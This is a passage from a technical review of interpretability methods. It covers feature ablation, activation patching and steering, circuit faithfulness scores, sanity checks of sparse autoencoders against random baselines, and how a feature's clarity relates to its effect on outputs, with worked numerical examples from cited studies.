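| Output restored by copying a alone into the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

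In the first network either feature alone is sufficient, in the second both are necessary, and in the third each makes a partial contribution. Ablation and denoising together can distinguish these cases. Integrated gradients can divide the credit between the features but cannot distinguish the cases, because it gives the same score in all three.

Sufficiency also depends on where a feature is in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who relied on denoising would miss the head.

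### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation h, giving h + αd. Varying the strength α shows how the output responds. Steering is usually meant to produce a behaviour, such as text about a given subject, and judging the resulting text is a separate measurement problem.

The effect of adding to a feature depends on the starting point. When a = b = 1, adding to a does nothing. When both are 0, the output rises with the added amount until it reaches 1, so adding 3 has the same effect as adding 1. A researcher who steered only from a = b = 1 would conclude that a does not affect the output.

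A successful push shows that the feature can influence the output, but not that the network ordinarily relies on the feature. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a simple classifier could read a concept accurately from the activations, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. In their view, an intervention supports a claim about the average effect of a particular edit on a particular measure over the tested prompts, but does not establish that the edited part is the only mechanism for the behaviour.

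### Importance depends on the other directions

Unlike the neurons' axes, the directions in a learned dictionary are usually not at right angles, so different ways of removing a feature can give different results. For example, let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be h = d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Setting the coefficient of d₁ to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8). Projecting d₁ out leaves (0, 0.8), because it also removes the part of d₂ that lies along d₁. If the output is the first coordinate, the first operation lowers it by 1 and the second by 1.6.

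Even if a researcher always zeroes coefficients, the measured effect of a feature depends on the rest of the basis. Suppose the second direction is (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), while the network and d₁ stay the same. The same activation is now 1.6 times d₁ plus 0.8 times (0, 1), and zeroing the coefficient of d₁ lowers the output by 1.6 instead of 1.

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the same activation h can be written with different coefficients. If the dictionary contains d₁, d₂ and a third direction parallel to h, a sparse autoencoder could rebuild h from the third direction alone. The coefficient of d₁ would then be zero, so ablating d₁ would have no effect.

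Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much this matters in practice. They kept the dictionary and a group of features G fixed, but computed the coefficients either with the SAE's own encoder or by a least-squares fit. For pairs of sentences that call for "is" or "are", they patched the group from one sentence (the donor) into the other (the recipient):

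h + D_G(z_donor − z_recipient),

where D_G holds the directions in the group. The two sets of coefficients give patches of different lengths, so a larger effect may only reflect a larger push. On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the encoder's patch switched the answer 175 times. After Zhang and colleagues scaled the least-squares patch to the same total length, it failed to switch 11 of those and switched one other. When they scaled it to cause the same overall shift in the model's next-word probabilities, the two patches agreed on all 304.

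### Scoring a set of features

Since features can be redundant or work only in combination, researchers also score whole sets, often called circuits. Let m(C) be the average output measure when the researcher ablates everything outside the set C, m(M) its value for the intact network, and m(∅) its value with everything ablated. M∖C stands for everything outside C. Arora and colleagues use these two scores:

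faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the set reproduces by itself. Completeness, in spite of its name, is the share that survives when the researcher ablates the set, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, the fact that integrated gradients add up to the change in output.)

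For y = min(1, a + b), the set {a} has a faithfulness of 1 because a alone can produce the whole output. Its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because b alone can produce the whole output too. Only {a, b} has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For ReLU(a + b − 1), {a} has a faithfulness of 0 because a cannot produce the output alone, and a completeness of 0 because the output disappears without a.

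Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components make the correct answer less likely. If y = a + b − c and all three features equal 1, the full network produces 1 but the set {a, b} produces 2, so its faithfulness is 2. The set {a} has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it omits two features whose effects cancel. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one set of features in the small language model Pythia-70M.

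The scores also depend on how they are measured. The published circuit for the John and Mary task recovered 87% of the margin by which GPT-2 favors the right name. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit could score above 100% or below 0% depending on whether they ablated components or the connections between them, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated each position in the sentence separately. The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model's margin is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%.

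### Which output, on which inputs?

All of these methods require the researcher to choose m. Most networks that classify images or predict words compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, then convert the logits to probabilities. For example, a picture of a dog might give logits of 5 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 0 for "car", with a feature for fur contributing 2 to both the "dog" and "cat" logits.

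| Output measure | With the fur feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | dog | dog |
| Logit for "dog" | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of "dog" | 73% | 71% |
| "Dog" logit minus "cat" logit | 1 | 1 |
| "Dog" logit minus "car" logit | 5 | 3 |

A feature that helps a network distinguish dogs from cars, but not dogs from cats, may have no effect on accuracy for a given picture. Accuracy changes only when the network switches from one answer to another, so using it to measure whether features matter can miss many that each contribute a little, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change the answer.

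Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most, because components of a language model mostly add to the logits. Probabilities change less evenly, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probabilities also tend to hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Measuring the probability missed one such head that the logit difference detected. But logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the corrupted run may lower the wrong answer's logit and so appear to restore the right answer.

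The measured effect depends just as much on the choice of inputs. A feature that is active on one word in ten thousand and shifts a logit by 5 whenever it is active has an average effect of 0.0005 over ordinary text. In patching, the components researchers can find depend on which words they corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in sentences like the one above, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the name. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

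### States the network never enters by itself

An intervention may put a network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b come from ReLUs and so are never negative. When both are 1, subtracting 2 from a changes the output from 1 to min(1, −1 + 1) = 0. This makes a look necessary, even though the output would stay at 1 for any value a can really take while b is 1.

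*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary patching can also move activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc although both values are normal. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in language models, including when they replaced activations with an SAE's reconstructions. Stronger interventions risk the same problem, and Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

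A shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, the intervention can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models to test whether researchers could detect this. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying these interventions.

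Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricts later neurons to the range of values they have on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for singular and plural verbs in one setting. There, an algorithm searched for an effective direction but could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The detectable form of the problem seems rare in the older models, but an algorithm that optimises a direction for its effect on the output may find a pathway the network does not normally use.

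## Would random features pass the same tests?

A high score on these tests means little if features that training never shaped would score just as well. To check this, some researchers trained an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, and others trained an SAE with random parts on an ordinary language model.

### An ordinary SAE on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random copy:

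- a copy with the weights the model had before any training
- a copy in which random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a copy randomised in the same way, except that it keeps the trained vectors for reading and predicting tokens

As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's usual vector replaced by a new random one every time the token occurred, so the input contained no information about which words were in the text.

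They scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance.

The descriptions of the random networks' features were often correct. One feature in an untrained copy responded to the word "papers", and one in a randomised copy responded to "small". A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may come from the text. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives (WD)z, which has the same few coefficients along new directions. In their small simulations, random networks sometimes made the structure sparser. Heap and colleagues left open whether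 this effect or the sparsity already in the text matters more in language models.

The smaller models were an exception to this overlap, as their random copies scored relatively low. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had good descriptions. The random copies' features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more generally had worse descriptions. The average score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

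### Artificial activations with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size of 3,200 and the correct target of 20 active features.

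They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost nothing. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. (The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

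In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The spread of frequencies helps explain this. The probabilities ran from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for about 1 − 10^(−4.3 × 0.09), or 59%, of all activations. An SAE that captured only those features accurately would explain more than half of the variance. Unequal frequencies cannot explain the result with equally common features, where the three designs must have rebuilt the activations from the wrong directions.

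### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared normal SAEs with three baselines, each restricted in a different part:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.
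- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Training adjusts the encoder freely.

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on explanation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three results, since the explanation and editing figures are from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the probing figure is from the Frozen Decoder. The table gives averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

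| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder, directions matched to the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the third row, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions to vary in the same way as real activations, so this baseline contains some information about the network.

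In the probing test, the researcher looks for a single feature that tracks a given concept, such as positive sentiment. They pick the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that feature alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 features each, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with that many, some will track a concept by chance. Probing separated random from trained features poorly in these SAEs, though the gap was wider at layer 19, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the Frozen Decoder at most 0.73.

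### The editing test

The editing scores come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing the others. The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the facts include its country, continent and language.

In the version for SAEs that *SAEBench* (2025) describes, the researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model then continues its text from the edited activation. If the target is the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages two fractions:

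score = ½ (cause + isolation),

where cause is how often the target fact changes as intended, and isolation is how often the other facts stay the same.

An edit that does nothing has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo also scores about 0.5, because its cause is near 1 and its isolation is near 0. An SAE that fails completely can score nearly as high. One Frozen Decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, but it still scored 0.485 on editing.

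A trained SAE's score of 0.72 on layer 12 of Gemma is thus only 0.22 above the floor of 0.50, and the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 or 0.56 is barely above it. On layer 19 and on Llama, the baselines came close to the trained SAEs only because the trained SAEs themselves scored between 0.51 and 0.53, just above the floor.

The mask is trained to select which features to copy, so a good score shows that the dictionary contains some useful combination of features, but not that any one feature stands for "country".

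### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder supplies the most striking results, but it can learn a good deal. Let d₀ be the starting direction of a feature and t any target at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the feature to

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 t.

This direction also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with d₀ is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its cosine with the target is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A feature can therefore seem to have moved little from its starting direction and still have a cosine with its target about thirty times the typical value for random directions.

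The average of several features can align with t even more closely than each feature does alone. Suppose four features start from unrelated directions and each moves towards t in this way. In their average, the component along t is still 0.6, but the four random parts partly cancel and shrink from 0.8 to about 0.4. The average then has a cosine of about 0.83 with t.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with an arbitrary target is below 10^−315. They conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently. The calculation rules out close alignment between a single feature and an arbitrary target, but partial alignment is still possible and may be enough to pass these tests.

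The paper's own results with tighter limits suggest that small movements matter. The editing score was 0.68 when the cosine had to be at least 0.95, which lets directions turn by up to about 18 degrees. It was 0.56 when the directions were uniformly random and could not move at all. Preventing that turn therefore lowered the score by 0.12, whereas limiting a fully trained SAE to 18 degrees lowered it by only 0.04.

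The two strict baselines lack this allowance, but only one part of each is random. An explanation score depends on which inputs activate a feature, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train their encoders freely, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder's high explanation score is weak evidence about random features. The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. In editing, the dictionary directions determine what the edit adds to the activation, and fixing them at random removed most of the margin over 0.5.

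So on this layer of Gemma, the explanation and editing tests can distinguish trained features from strictly random ones, but not reliably from soft-frozen ones. A soft-frozen direction that has moved as far as permitted still gets 64% of its squared length from its random starting point, so a feature can pass the tests even though most of its direction is arbitrary.

### Different features with similar scores

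If an SAE recovered the network's own features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

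Some unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other SAE responded to something else. On average, though, features that recurred in more SAEs had better explanation scores.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Larger SAEs can also combine features that smaller ones represent separately. An SAE with separate features for "blue" and "square" needs both to be active for a blue square, while a larger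 one can learn "blue square" as a single direction and need only one active feature. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a large one, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

How much an SAE's features depend on the random seed varies with the SAE's design. Leask and colleagues used older ReLU SAEs with fairly small dictionaries and found that 94% of features had a close match between SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

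Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, so each run may simply use different axes for the same region.

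The standard scores barely reflect such differences. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens and with 500 million. The smaller run did nearly as well as the larger on reconstruction and several other tests, and explanation scores did not consistently improve with more data. But only 2% of the smaller run's features met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching standard, compared with 29% for a run with 50 million tokens.

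### What a pass can certify

A good explanation score is evidence that a feature's description is accurate, but it does not show that the network learned the feature, since the "papers" feature came from a network that had learned nothing. Causal tests of a model's abilities are less open to this objection because a random network has no abilities to preserve or disrupt. Heap and colleagues note that one common measure, how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, makes sense only for the trained model.

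Passing a causal test shows the effect of a particular edit, but not that the network itself uses the direction or that another dictionary would contain it. The margin over a suitable baseline is better evidence than the raw score. Tests of explanation need a baseline with random encoder weights or an untrained network, and tests of editing need one with random dictionary directions.

Repeating the training with other seeds tests whether the same features reappear, which neither criterion checks. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied their procedure to a GPT-2 with random weights, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability is not sufficient either, because principal component analysis gives essentially the same directions every time it runs on the same data, whether or not people can interpret those directions or the network uses them.

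## Are the clearest features also the ones that matter most?

Studies of image classifiers and language models have found only a weak relationship, and sometimes none, between how clear a feature is to people and how much it affects the output. Researchers who search for clear features therefore can't count on finding the ones with the largest effects, or the reverse. The relationship is weak partly because a feature can affect the output in ways that the usual measures miss.

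### Class selectivity in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. They defined a neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

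Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded the increase in test loss, a measure of the network's errors on new images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was 0.095, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on a much larger set of photographs, selective neurons mattered no more than the others. They concluded that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that methods which focus on these neurons may mislead researchers.

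Class selectivity is only a proxy for how easily people can name a feature. A neuron that responds to fur is easy to name, but its selectivity is low because dogs, cats and bears all have fur. Selectivity can also be high for a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron responds equally to two of ten classes, say dogs and trucks, and to nothing else, its μ_rest is one ninth of its μ_max and it scores 0.8, the same as the dog neuron above. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also identifies neurons that carry information about several classes, and got similar results. They noted that they had not tested selectivity for features such as fur.

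### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop the automatic labelling of neurons with Broden. They confirmed that removing one neuron hardly changes overall accuracy, and that removing a selective neuron lowers it no more than removing other neurons does. But they also examined accuracy for each class separately.

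One neuron in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, so a large effect on a few classes can barely change overall accuracy.

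For more than half of the neurons in this layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of that could be chance, because this counts the largest drop among 365 classes, and each class had only 200 test images. However, the affected classes usually matched what the neuron responded to. For example, removing a neuron for waterfalls mainly lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing random directions in the same layer also lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than removing neurons did.

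By this measure, more selective neurons mattered more. So did neurons that overlapped more closely with a Broden label, and that overlap is a much closer measure of nameability than class selectivity. This second correlation was weaker, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons aligned with a concept spread their contribution over many classes. Even so, a neuron's overlap with each concept helped predict which class would suffer most if the neuron were removed. A simple classifier given these overlaps was trained on neurons from three copies of the network and tested on neurons from two others. It picked the right class in 39% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

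Clarity and importance to a class also fell together when a version of AlexNet was trained with dropout on its fifth layer. Dropout switched off a random half of that layer's neurons at each training step, which discourages a network from relying on any one neuron. Far fewer of the layer's neurons then matched a label, and removing a neuron did much less damage to the class it affected most.

### Do networks need selective neurons?

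Ablation can miss redundant neurons, and it cannot show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place, because the rest of the network has adapted to whichever neurons it has. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table shows the effect of penalising it in three image classifiers.

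| Network and data | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of α they tried. At the largest, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

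A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. In most layers, even this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so those layers had become less selective in every basis. In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum hardly changed. These layers, near the output, apparently still separated the classes, but in directions that no longer lined up with the neurons.

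These results show that ordinary networks learn more class selectivity than they need. Ordinary networks may still rely on their selective neurons, since the retrained networks may solve the task differently. The results also don't show that networks can do without nameable features, because a network full of neurons for fur, wheels and windows could still incur little penalty. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing neurons selective for edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

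Zhou and colleagues reproduced the original finding that a neuron's class selectivity doesn't predict its effect on overall performance. The original warning that selective neurons mislead researchers is much less convincing, because someone who studied the bed neuron would correctly learn how the network recognises bedrooms, even though that neuron barely affects overall performance.

### Explanation scores and steering scores

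In October 2025, Wang and colleagues compared explanation scores with steering success in language models. They measured steering with the score from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a language model bring a given concept into its answers. To test an SAE, the researcher amplifies a feature and checks whether the model's answers include the concept in that feature's written description.

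The model answers ordinary instructions while the researcher amplifies the feature. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any rating is 0. The invented examples below are answers to a request for an omelette recipe, with "baseball" as the concept.

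| Answer | C | I | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe without baseball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The word "baseball" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A good recipe with one awkward mention of baseball | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A good recipe that works baseball in naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths for each concept. They used five instructions to pick the best strength and five others to calculate the final score.

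They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). Each SAE had about 16,000 features. For each SAE, they averaged the explanation scores of 100 randomly chosen features and did the same with the steering scores. Steering was generally poor, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 for the three models. Any answer with all three ratings above 0 scores at least 1, so at most 17% of the answers can have had all three above 0.

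To compare the two rankings of SAEs, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, τ. Take every pair of SAEs and check whether the one with the better explanation score also has the better steering score. Leaving aside ties, for which their version makes a correction,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Suppose four SAEs are ranked A, B, C, D by explanation and B, A, C, D by steering. The rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0, and opposite rankings give −1.

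Kendall's τ across the 90 SAEs was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. About 65% of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs were therefore in the same order on both measures, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

| Active features per token | τ | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
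| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so unrelated scores would give values between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. The negative values could therefore easily be due to chance, and only the result for the sparsest SAEs stands out clearly.

Sparsity may also explain part of the overall relationship. Sparser SAEs generally had better explanation scores, so if they also steered better, explanation and steering scores would rise together even if clarity had no effect on steering. Each of the six coefficients in the table compares SAEs of similar sparsity. Their average is 0.17, and its confidence interval includes zero.

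Wang and colleagues compared whole SAEs, and the two scores could be related quite differently among the features of a single SAE. Suppose one SAE has a feature with an explanation score of 0.9 and a steering score of 0.2, and another feature with scores of 0.7 and 0.4. In a second SAE, one feature has scores of 0.7 and 0, and the other has scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The first SAE has the higher average on both measures, but within each SAE the clearer feature steers worse. A researcher therefore can't use a positive τ between SAEs to decide which features of a given SAE to choose.

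Language models also assigned both scores, using the same written descriptions. A wrong description lowers the explanation score. It also lowers the steering score, because the judge then checks the answers for the wrong concept. This shared source of error should make the two scores agree more, which makes their weak agreement more notable.

### Features that track the input and features that drive the output

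In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer one reason for the weak agreement. They argue that features tend to either track the input or drive the output, and that few do both.

For each feature, they multiplied its direction by the weights that turn the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the feature should promote, at least if later layers don't transform it much. From this list they calculated two numbers:

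- The **input score** is the fraction of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in the list.
- The **output score** measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the list when the researcher amplifies the feature. The researcher gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", takes the highest-ranked token from the list, and multiplies its probability by a factor that falls with its rank. The score is the difference between this product with and without the amplification.

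Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and only a few features in the whole sample scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

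The "primary" feature did change the output, since "school" often follows "primary". The few features with high scores on both measures behaved similarly. Amplifying one for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and amplifying one for "mission" produced "statement". Predicting the next word requires information about the current one, so a feature that records the current word may be essential even if amplifying it never produces that word. Such a feature would get no credit on a test based on whether "primary" appears in the generated text.

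The input score only compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes, so it is not a general measure of clarity. The "hair" feature may respond to an easily described set of contexts in which "hair" is a likely next word, but its input score would still be 0.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether they could use the output score to find features that steer well. They used concepts and features from *AxBench* on two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times the unfiltered scores. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the benchmark's published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. The filter also makes the task easier, because it drops every concept whose feature scores below 0.1. Asking the model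 to include the concept, instead of steering it, scored about 1.07.

### Selecting features by their effect

Wang and colleagues proposed another way to select features, which ignores the content of the output. They amplified one feature by a factor of 10 after a neutral opening and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, −log p falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They kept the features with the largest changes in either direction.

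| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in −log p | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Their abstract reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. They also tried several selections for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so part of the gain may be luck.

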